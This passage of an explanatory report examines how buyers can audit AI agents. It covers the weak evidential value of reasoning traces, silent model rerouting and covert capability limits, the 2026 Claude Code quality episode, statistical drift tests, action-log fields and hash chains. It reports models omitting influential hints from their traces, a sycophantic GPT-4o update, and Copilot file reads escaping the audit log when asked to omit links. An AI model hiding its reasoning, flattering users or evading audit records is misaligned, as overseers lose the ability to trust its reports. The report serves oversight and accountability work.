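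The same reasoning panel may be less useful to a buyer after an upgrade. A retailer that learned to spot trouble in a 2025 model's traces can't assume that a 2026 model's traces will include the same signs.

### What the refund trace is evidence of

Li and colleagues suggest a practice that suits the retailer well. Anyone who makes a claim about a trace should state which text they examined and list the links between that text and the claim. Each link is supported by a test, unsupported after a test, or assumed. From their study of the expert hints, they conclude that a university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by a hint on similar questions, but couldn't show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

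The retailer's inference takes more steps and is weaker than theirs, because they worked with raw text and the retailer probably has a summary. For "Checked the order number" to explain the payment, the summary must match the raw text, the raw text must reflect the model's computation, and the payment must have depended on that reasoning. The retailer has tested none of these conditions, so it can conclude from the trace only that the product displayed those words.

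A factor's absence from the trace is also weak evidence that it had no influence. In the hint experiments, models repeatedly changed their answers because of hints that their traces left out. So the vendor can't rule out that the customer's similar name influenced the payment just because the reasoning never mentions it.

An incriminating line in a trace deserves more attention than a reassuring one. If the raw text says that the agent settled for a customer with a similar name, the retailer has a specific hypothesis to check against the order database, the log and a set of repeated requests. The line could still be wrong about the cause, but ignoring it would be reckless. A vendor that offers reassuring traces as proof can hardly dismiss this one as unreliable.

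## How can a buyer know which version answered?

If the retailer resent the 3 March request to its refund agent, a different version might answer. To interpret the result, the retailer needs to know which version answered each time.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, stays fixed, but an alias is a name that the vendor can point at a different snapshot. If the retailer's software requests an alias, the vendor can change the model behind the refund agent overnight without the retailer doing anything.

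Vendors handle model names and updates differently. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay from the non-profit research group TAIRC, compares their documentation. Anthropic describes its Claude identifiers as pinned snapshots that don't change after release. Google has stable names, which usually stay fixed, and "latest" aliases, which move to newer releases. It promises advance notice of breaking changes to a "latest" alias. OpenAI publishes notices before it retires a model and advises developers to test the replacement first. The essay doesn't treat aliases as irresponsible, since they bring improvements without any work for the customer. But a buyer who tests an alias can't assume the results will still hold a month later.

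The same essay describes how Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that some scores rose while others fell. Code from the newer versions at first seemed less likely to run, but it did better once the researchers corrected superficial formatting. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that readers had confused behaviour with capability, because a model can answer a prompt differently without becoming less capable. Their objection also applies to any other test for version changes.

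The harness can also run a different version from the one a customer requested, so even a careful customer can be wrong about which model is running. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which developers run on their own computers. According to the product's *Changelog*, Anthropic removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude Code on its own API on 4 March 2026 and moved everyone who had pinned those models to Opus 4.6. A week later, it fixed a fault on three cloud platforms that had caused subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task) to run on older models than the customer's alias should have selected.

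In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the update on 25 April, and ChatGPT's release notes listed it. But OpenAI later admitted, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the notes lacked detail about what was different, and that it hadn't communicated proactively about the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

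A snapshot would protect a buyer from that kind of surprise, but it keeps only the model from changing. The fault that JD42 reported in GPT-5.2's reasoning summaries appeared months after the snapshot's date.

### What can change behind the same model name

The name on a customer's screen can stay the same when the system behind it changes. The vendor can rewrite the system prompt, release a new harness or change the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. A safety filter can send some requests to another model, and the company that hosts the model can run it at a lower numerical precision.

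OpenAI's coding product, Codex, can reroute requests from one model to another. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers check requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for suspicious cybersecurity activity and send high-risk ones to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field. The forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes how a paying user noticed on 12 February 2026 that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user switched on detailed logging and found gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the response's model field. They later reported that it had happened again, even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

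OpenAI had documented the practice in general, but this user saw no notice when it happened. The company had added a notice to a test version of its command-line tool and promised to extend it to the other Codex products within days. Customers who use the API directly get clearer treatment. If their traffic exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model and return an error labelled "cyber_policy". The error interrupts their work, but it keeps them from mistaking one model's answer for another's.

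Fallback can affect results noticeably. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, visibly routes some requests on cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of agent tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6 per cent. The combined score was 22.0 per cent, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15 per cent of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the two models exactly.

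At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction that customers could not see. When it detected work on developing advanced AI models, it still answered, but with what Anthropic called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the restriction in the model's 319-page system card, a safety document, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the restriction visible.

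Anthropic deserves some credit, since the critics learned of the restriction from the company's own document. But a customer who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the restriction or an ordinary failure had caused it. A record of the model's name presumably wouldn't have helped, because the same model answered in either case.

The numerical precision a host uses to run a model is even harder to observe. A model's weights are numbers, and a host can save memory and money by storing them with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. This slightly changes the model's calculations and sometimes its answers. It matters most for open-weight models, because many companies may host the same model under the same name at different prices.

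### Claude Code, February to April 2026

Claude Code's prompt, effort setting and harness all changed within two months, and both Anthropic and its users left detailed records.

Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in February with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason instead of giving it a fixed budget. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. It listed the change in the changelog that day, explained it in a pop-up and began displaying the current setting on screen. Some people still missed it, including a developer who wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had noticed only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

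The reasoning text began to disappear from the interface in the same week. The dates come from *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a user's analysis of 6,852 session files that Claude Code saved on their own machines between 30 January and 1 April. The text was visible in every case until 4 March. It was hidden in 1.5 per cent of cases on 5 March, 58.4 per cent on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. Anthropic's changelog entry for the change is dated 1 April.

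The files also recorded what the agent had done. It read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Edits to files that the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6.2 per cent of all edits to 33.7 per cent. The user interrupted the agent 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the earlier period and 5.9 times in the later one.

After the reasoning text was hidden, benvanik used the length of the encrypted signature attached to each block to estimate how much the model was reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, signature length closely tracked text length (a correlation of 0.971). By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by late February and 560 in the first days of March, then rose to 600 after 12 March.

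Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the text was "a UI-only change" that did not affect the reasoning or its budget. The change saved time, he said, because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries, and users could turn them back on. He also said that missing text in the saved files had probably distorted the analysis. To explain the earlier decline, he pointed to adaptive thinking, which he dated to 9 February, and to the lower default effort level.

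The user's own figures support Cherny's main point, that hiding the text did not reduce the reasoning. The estimate rose slightly between the first days of March and the period after 12 March, when it should have fallen if hiding the text had reduced the reasoning. But missing text can't explain the whole result, because the estimate relied on signatures and most of the fall came while the text was still visible.

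The analysis has other weaknesses. Claude wrote it, as the user states at the top. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across more projects. One of the most striking figures comes from a script for catching excuses and premature stopping, which fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The user wrote that script in response to the problem, so the earlier zero isn't much of a baseline. The early February baseline also ends the day before the date Cherny gave for adaptive thinking, so the comparison may be partly between two models.

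Complaints spread anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that the analysis appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, but the company denied that the changes were related to a shortage, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*.

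Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes. Anthropic called the lower effort default "the wrong tradeoff" and said it had reversed that change on 7 April.

A faulty update on 26 March caused the next problem. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, because resending it was slow and costly. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users saw forgetfulness and repetition. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

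On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

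The API was unaffected because developers who called Claude from their own software set the effort level, wrote the system prompt and managed the conversation history themselves. The changes did affect Anthropic's Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents. A refund agent built on the SDK could have become worse in April while one that used the same model through the API did not.

| Change in Claude Code | In effect from | Changelog entry | Reversed or fixed |
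|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 4 March, for Max and Team subscribers | 7 April |
| Reasoning text hidden | 5 to 12 March, by benvanik's count | 1 April | Not reversed; a setting restores summaries |
| Earlier reasoning dropped at every turn | 26 March | None by 18 April | 10 April |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | None by 18 April | 20 April |

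The changelog had dozens of entries for some versions, yet a reader couldn't have reconstructed the episode from it. The entries about effort don't match. In April, Anthropic listed a move from medium to high for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using API keys or cloud platforms. Of these groups, only Team subscribers appeared in the March entry, so the others must have moved to medium at some point without an entry. Max subscribers appear in March but not in April, although the reversal covered everyone, according to the postmortem.

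### What the users' logs could and couldn't settle

The session files showed almost to the day when the text was hidden. They also showed that the agent had started reading less before it edited, but they couldn't show why. The combined effect of the changes looked like a vague general decline because Anthropic had released each one to a different share of users, on a different schedule that only Anthropic could see.

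Anthropic also struggled to identify the problems. It began looking into the reports in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced them. Many staff were using different builds from the public one. Two unrelated internal changes made the reasoning bug harder to find, and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic thanked users for posting specific, reproducible examples, which it said had allowed it to find the problems.

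The postmortem doesn't explain everything in the user's data, because the earliest of its three changes dates from 4 March and estimated reasoning had fallen by two thirds before the end of February. Adaptive thinking may fully explain that drop. The report's author disagreed, writing on Hacker News as noxa that reasoning stayed shallow even with adaptive thinking off and effort at the maximum, and alleging that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to load. The analysis shows large swings by hour of day, but some hours had very few samples (1 a.m. had 13), and Anthropic denies degrading its models to cope with demand. Outsiders can't determine the cause from session files.

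InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions two more Reddit reports. Users found that Claude Code was delegating work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in verbose logs. Another user claimed that the instruction to be brief was still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn it. This user quoted the words "short and concise", which aren't in the line Anthropic published, so they may come from a different instruction.

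The user could do this only because the files still existed. Claude Code automatically deletes old sessions, by default after a few weeks, and noxa observed that anyone who hadn't changed that setting or kept copies could rely only on memory.

### Where a buyer can look today

The model name in an API response is the first thing to save. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all return one, and in the Codex case the name was enough to reveal the substitution. It is grade 1 evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale because the vendor controls it. An agent may call several models during one task, so the buyer needs the name from every call.

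A buyer can see more when the harness runs on their own machine. On 16 April, the day it introduced the faulty prompt line, Anthropic gave Claude Code users a setting that copies complete API requests and responses into their own logs. The requests contain the system prompt and the effort value, so a buyer with the setting on can compare this week's system prompt with last week's, even if Anthropic hasn't announced a change. When the harness runs on the vendor's servers, as it does in many business products, the buyer doesn't see those requests.

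| What can change | Where a buyer can look | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, including fallback to another model | The model name in each API response; a notice in some products | Calls that a hosted product makes in the background |
| System prompt | The outgoing request, if the harness runs on the buyer's machine | The prompt of a hosted product |
| Reasoning effort | The product's settings display; the value in the request | Defaults in products that don't display them |
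| Harness | The version number and the changelog | Changes the vendor doesn't list, or makes on its own servers |
| Safeguards that weaken an answer | A notice, if the vendor provides one | Which answers they affected, if it doesn't |
| Hosting precision | No standard field in any of the three vendors' responses | Usually everything |

OpenAI's older API format has included a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company alters the setup that runs its models. It can show a developer that something changed, but not what.

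Anthropic promised in its postmortem to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly and to make such changes easier to review. The measures it listed were mostly internal, and it didn't promise to publish each change. It still publishes the changelog, where the entries for November 2026 include at least one change to Claude Code's guidance to the model about which typefaces to use by default.

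### Testing from outside

A buyer can sometimes detect a change by switching between the old and new versions. A developer on Google's forum suspected that an update to a coding tool was cutting off long answers. *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade* describes how the problem disappeared when the developer went back to the previous version and returned when they updated again. The developer then repeated the downgrade. Because the model and prompts stayed the same throughout, the tool's new version was the likely cause. This test is easy and persuasive, but it works only if the vendor lets customers install old versions.

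A buyer who can't do that can rerun a fixed set of prompts on a schedule. The retailer might choose 400 past refund cases with known correct outcomes, run them every week in a test environment that can't pay anyone, and save each answer with the date, model name, harness version and settings.

Suppose the agent gets 82 per cent of the cases right one week and 75 per cent the next. To judge whether that is more than luck, the retailer divides the difference by the amount of variation it would expect if nothing had changed:

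z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[2p(1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, p is their average (0.785) and n is the number of prompts in each run (400). The difference is 0.07 and the expected variation is 0.029, so z is about 2.4. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than 2 per cent of comparisons, and the retailer therefore has good reason to investigate.

Smaller changes need far more prompts. Suppose the retailer wants to detect a fall from 80 to 77 per cent, similar in size to the drop that Anthropic found when it tested its prompt line. It wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real fall of that size, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. For independent sets of prompts, the number needed in each run is:

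n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The retailer needs about 2,940 prompts per run. With 400, it would detect such a fall less than one time in five.

The retailer can often manage with fewer prompts by comparing the runs prompt by prompt, because both use the same prompts. Cases that the agent gets right both times, or wrong both times, then drop out of the comparison. If 5 per cent of cases go from right to wrong and 2 per cent go from wrong to right, the overall fall is 3 points, and about 610 prompts are enough to detect it. If the agent's answers vary so much from run to run that 20 per cent of cases switch one way or the other, the retailer needs about 1,740 prompts to detect the same fall.

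A weekly test at the 5 per cent significance level will produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes, so the retailer should repeat any surprising run before it complains to the vendor.

The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. A set of short, single requests would have missed the bug of 26 March, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The retailer could also send the same prompts to a pinned snapshot through the API. If the product's scores fall and the snapshot's don't, the cause is probably in the harness, the prompt or the settings. This comparison could have narrowed the search considerably in the Claude Code episode.

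Scoring answers as right or wrong throws away information, because a model can change its wording, length or habits without changing its score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts themselves. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service and several from a reference copy of the model. A formula then measures how alike any two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where they have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from one set should resemble the answers in the other about as much as those in its own. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, measures the departure from this:

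MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and a pair of answers counts as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model answers "refund" 70 per cent of the time and "refuse" 30 per cent, while the service splits evenly. Two reference answers match 58 per cent of the time, two service answers match 50 per cent of the time, and one answer from each also match 50 per cent of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. For identical models it would be zero, apart from chance. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate MMD² each time to find out how large a value chance alone could produce.

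With an average of ten answers per prompt, the researchers' test had a median power of 77.4 per cent to detect changes such as quantisation and further training. They then ran it on commercial services that hosted four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The test couldn't show why the answers differed, and the differences don't necessarily mean that quality was lower.

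The retailer can't run a reference copy of Claude or GPT because their weights are secret. If it saved answers from before a suspected change, it can use those as the reference instead. The comparison would show whether the service had changed since then, but not whether the retailer was getting the advertised model in the first place.

A dishonest host might also recognise the test, since repeated copies of one prompt look unusual. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. The tester runs a genuine copy of the model many times on the same prompt and ranks the service's answer among the results. If the service is running the same model, its answers should be spread evenly through the rankings. This method also requires a model that the tester can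 run.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on text alone work poorly when a host makes subtle changes or substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. If a host diverts one request in ten to a model that scores 10 points lower, the average score falls by one point. By the formula above, a buyer would need more than 25,000 prompts per run to detect that drop from a starting score of 80 per cent. Cai and colleagues got stronger results from log probabilities, which measure how likely the model considers each next word, but many services don't provide them.

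## What must an action log contain?

Once the retailer knows which version of its refund agent ran on 3 March, it still has to find out what the agent did. It can't establish that from the reasoning trace.

To use a tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The harness runs the tool and can record what it sent and what came back. This record doesn't depend on how the model later describes the work.

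Some of the model's own words still get into the log. Suppose the refund tool requires a reason for each payment, and the model fills in "order number verified". The harness logs those words accurately, but they are no better evidence of a check than the same words on the screen. To confirm the check, the auditor needs the separate entry for the database query. The log also doesn't show that a payment went through, only that the harness requested it. To confirm that the money left the account, the retailer has to look at its payment system.

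### One entry, field by field

In one possible version of events, order 8841 belongs to customer 2075, the database returns that customer correctly, and the agent then pays customer 3160. The log entry for the payment might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:07:32 UTC | Place the payment before or after the lookup, and before or after any change to the system |
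| Version identifier | Model snapshot, system prompt 14, harness 2.3 | Find the right line in the version history and rerun the same version |
| User | Service clerk 117 | Ask the person who started the task what they requested |
| Agent | refund-agent-02 | Check what this agent had permission to do |
| Tool | issue_refund | See which operation the harness carried out |
| Arguments | Order 8841, customer 3160, 4,200 euros | Compare the customer with the one the database returned |
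| Result | Accepted, payment reference 60418 | Find the matching entry in the payment system |
| Approval | None needed: automatic below 5,000 euros | Find out whether a person could have stopped the payment |
| Data touched | Order 8841, bank details of customer 3160 | Work out whose data the agent used |
| Link to previous entry | 938 | Check that nobody has altered the earlier entries |

With this entry and the one for the lookup, the retailer can rule out a fault in its own database within minutes but still doesn't know why the agent switched customers.

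A careless design can make some of these fields useless. "Approved" might mean that a manager read the case, that a manager clicked a button without reading it, or that a rule let the payment through. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each approval name the person responsible and record their reasons, what the approval covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. The identity fields can also be wrong. In *Audit log property generated from default Data Loss Prevention policy* (2025), Microsoft told customers about an entry that listed a Microsoft email address as the user. It should have listed "Microsoft Corporation" because the system had made the change.

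### What the emerging standard records

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs record their operation, is developing a shared format for AI systems. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded.

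The format covers tool calls less fully. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and, where available, its type and an identifier for the call. Software that follows the conventions leaves out the arguments and the result unless somebody switches them on. The conventions list no tool-call fields for the user, an approval or a link to the previous entry. With these defaults, the retailer would learn that issue_refund ran at 14:07 without an error, but not who received the money.

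TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the spec suits a developer who wants to trace a fault to a particular build of an agent. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent to act, within what limits, and whether those limits held. Engineers can add their own fields for this, but other companies' tools may not recognise them.

Engineers also often keep only a sample of spans, and the conventions specify which fields should be available at sampling time. A sample is enough to measure how long a typical refund takes, but if the harness keeps one span in ten at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that it discarded the span for the 3 March payment.

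The format isn't finished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 and that it had no official release by 21 August. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, a product that relays and logs traffic between a company's software and the models it uses. Wang points out that a gateway records only what passes through it. If the refund agent looks up orders inside its own harness, the gateway won't record the lookup, so somebody has to add logging to the harness too.

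### How a hash chain reveals later changes

The fields in an entry are worth little if someone can quietly edit them afterwards. A hash function turns any text or number into a short code, its hash, and a change to the input almost always changes the hash. A hash chain calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record in entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the designer chooses a fixed starting value.

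A toy hash function that can be worked out on a pocket calculator shows how this works. It starts with a hash of 1. For each new record, it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash.

| Entry | Record | Calculation before dividing by 997 | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up order 8841 | 31 × 1 + 8841 = 8,872 | 896 |
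| 2 | Database returns customer 2075 | 31 × 896 + 2075 = 29,851 | 938 |
| 3 | Agent pays customer 3160 | 31 × 938 + 3160 = 32,238 | 334 |

Suppose an employee of the vendor later changes entry 2 so that the database appears to have returned customer 3160. The payment would then appear to be the fault of the retailer's database. But the new record gives a hash of 29, and the log still has 938, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch. If the employee replaces 938 with 29, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which now gives 71 where the log has 334.

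In the toy version, a forger could add 997 to any record without changing its hash. Real systems use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256, for which nobody has publicly shown two different inputs with the same hash.

The employee can still hide the edit by also changing 334 to 71, which makes the whole chain consistent. Even with millions of entries, a computer can recalculate the hashes quickly. The retailer can catch this only if it holds a copy of the old final hash, 334, somewhere the vendor can't reach. Every night, the vendor could send the latest hash to its customers or deposit it with an outside timestamping service. Entries written since the last deposit would remain unprotected, so someone could edit the 14:07 payment before that night's deposit without leaving a sign.

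Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Without entry 3, the first two entries still pass every check and the chain stops at 938. A copy of 334 held elsewhere would expose this too.

A hash chain can't reveal events that nobody logged. If the harness has no code to record database lookups, the chain links one payment to the next and shows no gap where the lookups happened. It also can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. To check that, the retailer needs a second source, such as its payment system. It could compare the refunds there with those in the agent's log and look up any that appear in only one.

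The company that runs the log is therefore the hardest party to guard against. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems while they run. For fifteen of them, a major provider already has the underlying commercial technology in production, but Ansari notes that this readiness holds only when the company deploying the system cooperates.

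### A design for a full audit trail

Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain in a log that covers a model's whole life, from training data to use. Small pieces of code attached to the company's existing tools report events such as the start of a training run, a test result or a change to a prompt. People enter their own decisions into the same log, including approvals and temporary exceptions to the rules. An auditor can then filter the log by model or deployment, put the events in order and compare two versions.

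Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, the model, the dataset, the deployment, free-form details and the two hashes. A signature is optional. There are no separate fields for a tool's arguments and result, so a company logging refunds this way would have to put both under details. An industry could add requirements to the core. In one example, a high-risk system would need an approval on record before anyone could log its deployment as complete.

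The design also works when companies won't show one another their logs. A model developer could publish a signed reference to a log entry, along with the version's name and hashes of the relevant files. An auditor working for the retailer could then confirm that the version in the refund agent matched the one in the developer's log, without seeing the developer's data.

The researchers built part of this as an open-source Python library. It records training runs, datasets, approvals and requests to a running model in a single file, and links the entries with a SHA-256 hash chain. A checking function recalculates the chain and gives the position of the first mismatch. For each request, the library stores the response time, hashes of the request and response, and an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of the response is genuine, but nobody can recover the response from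 it, so the retailer would still need the copy.

Replaying the chain reveals most alterations to the log but not truncation, because a shortened chain still passes the check. Ojewale and colleagues overstate the check when they write that it reveals both. Their wider design allows for outside timestamping, which would solve the problem, but the library keeps only a local file.

Their evaluation is thin. They show that the library works and describe two invented cases, in which a bank investigates bad mortgage advice and a hospital group notices delays in following up abnormal test results after its doctors began using an AI system to draft visit notes. The hospital group could use the trail to see when the prompts changed and whether doctors had to review each draft, but staff would still have to go through the patients' charts. The researchers describe the overhead as modest but publish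 no measurements of speed or storage, and they didn't test whether the trail helps auditors reach better conclusions. They call for field experiments on such questions. They acknowledge that a trail records the order of events but doesn't show that one caused another.

### When Copilot read files without a record

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents. When it opens a file for someone, Microsoft's audit log should record which file it opened. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security company Pistachio, was trying to trigger entries in this log to test a product. He noticed that the log sometimes had no record of a file Copilot had summarised.

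In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman describes how he could cause the gap at will just by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. This worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way, although Copilot shows people only files they already have permission to see.

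Korman calls the log empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. Either way, the company couldn't tell which document Copilot had read. The pattern suggests that the software recorded only the files it linked to in its answer, when it should have recorded every file it opened. This is a guess, since Korman doesn't report a cause, but it would explain how the wording of a request could affect the log.

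Korman reported the problem on 4 July. Microsoft's security team began trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day.

Korman then asked about a CVE number, the identifier that lets customers look up a known security flaw. Microsoft replied that it issues these numbers only when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy, the company said instead that it had rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical". Korman accepts that this second reason fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it did not plan to inform customers.

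Microsoft could have learned of the problem much earlier. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, AI start-up founder Michael Bargury described errors in how Copilot's file access was logged.

The fix appears to work. In a single independent test, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. Microsoft therefore deserves credit for repairing the log within about six weeks of Korman's report.

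Microsoft's silence is harder to defend, because automatic updates protect only future entries and customers also had to decide how far to trust the old ones. A hospital investigating who had read a patient's file in May 2025 might have cleared someone because the log had no entry for them. Microsoft could have told customers through its message centre, which it used four months later to announce the much smaller mistake about the email address. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the case as an incident because the logs were incomplete. Neither Korman nor heise online reports a theft that used the gap, but such a theft would have been difficult to find.

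Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own agents, had a similar problem. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. In August 2025, they created an agent and took actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. After 24 hours, four types of action still had no log entry. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation logging and published the new version without any of these changes being logged. An outsider could then have questioned the agent anonymously, and this would not have been logged either, because the usual Copilot entry requires a logged-in user.

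Microsoft fixed all four in October 2025. In November, Datadog found that two of them, the entries for changes to login requirements and to conversation logging, had become unreliable again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 its engineers said they couldn't reproduce the fault. A buyer who checked the log only in October would have been wrong to trust it in November.

### How long the vendor keeps the log, and who can read it

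The vendor may delete a complete and genuine log before anyone needs it. If it keeps entries for 90 days, it deletes the entry for 3 March at the beginning of June, but a customer who notices a missing refund while preparing a tax return may complain months later. Ojewale and colleagues recommend including the retention policy in the log, so that an auditor who finds nothing can tell whether entries have expired. The law sets minimum retention periods for some systems, but a buyer can ask for a longer one in the contract.

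The buyer also needs to be able to read the log. Microsoft offers business customers three routes to Copilot's history: the audit log, separate compliance records in each user's mailbox, and an interface for software. Since late 2025, it has also logged administrators' actions on Copilot agents by default, including deployments and changes to settings (Microsoft, 2025). Even with access, the records can be hard to use. When Office 365 for IT Pros retrieved some compliance records, the preview of Copilot's response was blank, and it had to use a specialist tool to find the full text, which was encoded.

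OpenAI and Anthropic also let large customers export records of how their staff use ChatGPT and Claude through compliance interfaces. These exports cover the vendors' own applications. If the retailer's refund agent calls GPT or Claude through the API from another company's harness, that harness holds the record of the payment, and neither vendor's export will include it. Claude Code's option to copy full requests and responses comes closer to an action log because each request includes the results of earlier tool calls.

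Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in the documentation of only a minority of agents, so public documentation is little help in comparing products. Before signing, the retailer should ask for a real export from a test account, including the arguments and results of tool calls. If the log has a hash chain, the export must contain the exact records and hashes. The retailer can then recompute the hashes instead of trusting the vendor's calculation when a dashboard displays "log verified".

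### Privacy, cost and other objections

Action logs can harm the people whose information they contain. The refund entry includes a customer's bank details and shows what an identifiable clerk did, and a log of everything people typed to an agent could include medical history or passwords. OpenTelemetry cites sensitivity, storage costs and regulation as reasons to leave such content out by default. Ojewale and colleagues worry that companies could use logs to monitor their workers. They recommend that companies record as little personal data as possible and keep a record of each time someone inspects the log.

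A company can meet most of this objection by keeping sensitive details in separate storage with stricter access, and recording a customer number and a reference to those details in the action log. OpenTelemetry recommends this arrangement for live systems that handle sensitive data. It also lets the company delete a person's details without breaking the hash chain, if the chain covers only the reference and a hash of the details. The hash needs a secret key, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible bank account number and look for a match.

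The law firm Redgrave has warned that Copilot's records could make lawsuits more burdensome, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. If the records show that Copilot opened certain files while answering a question, the other side might demand those files, even if Copilot barely used them. Companies should consider this when deciding how long to keep the records, but the same records might also help clear a company of an accusation.

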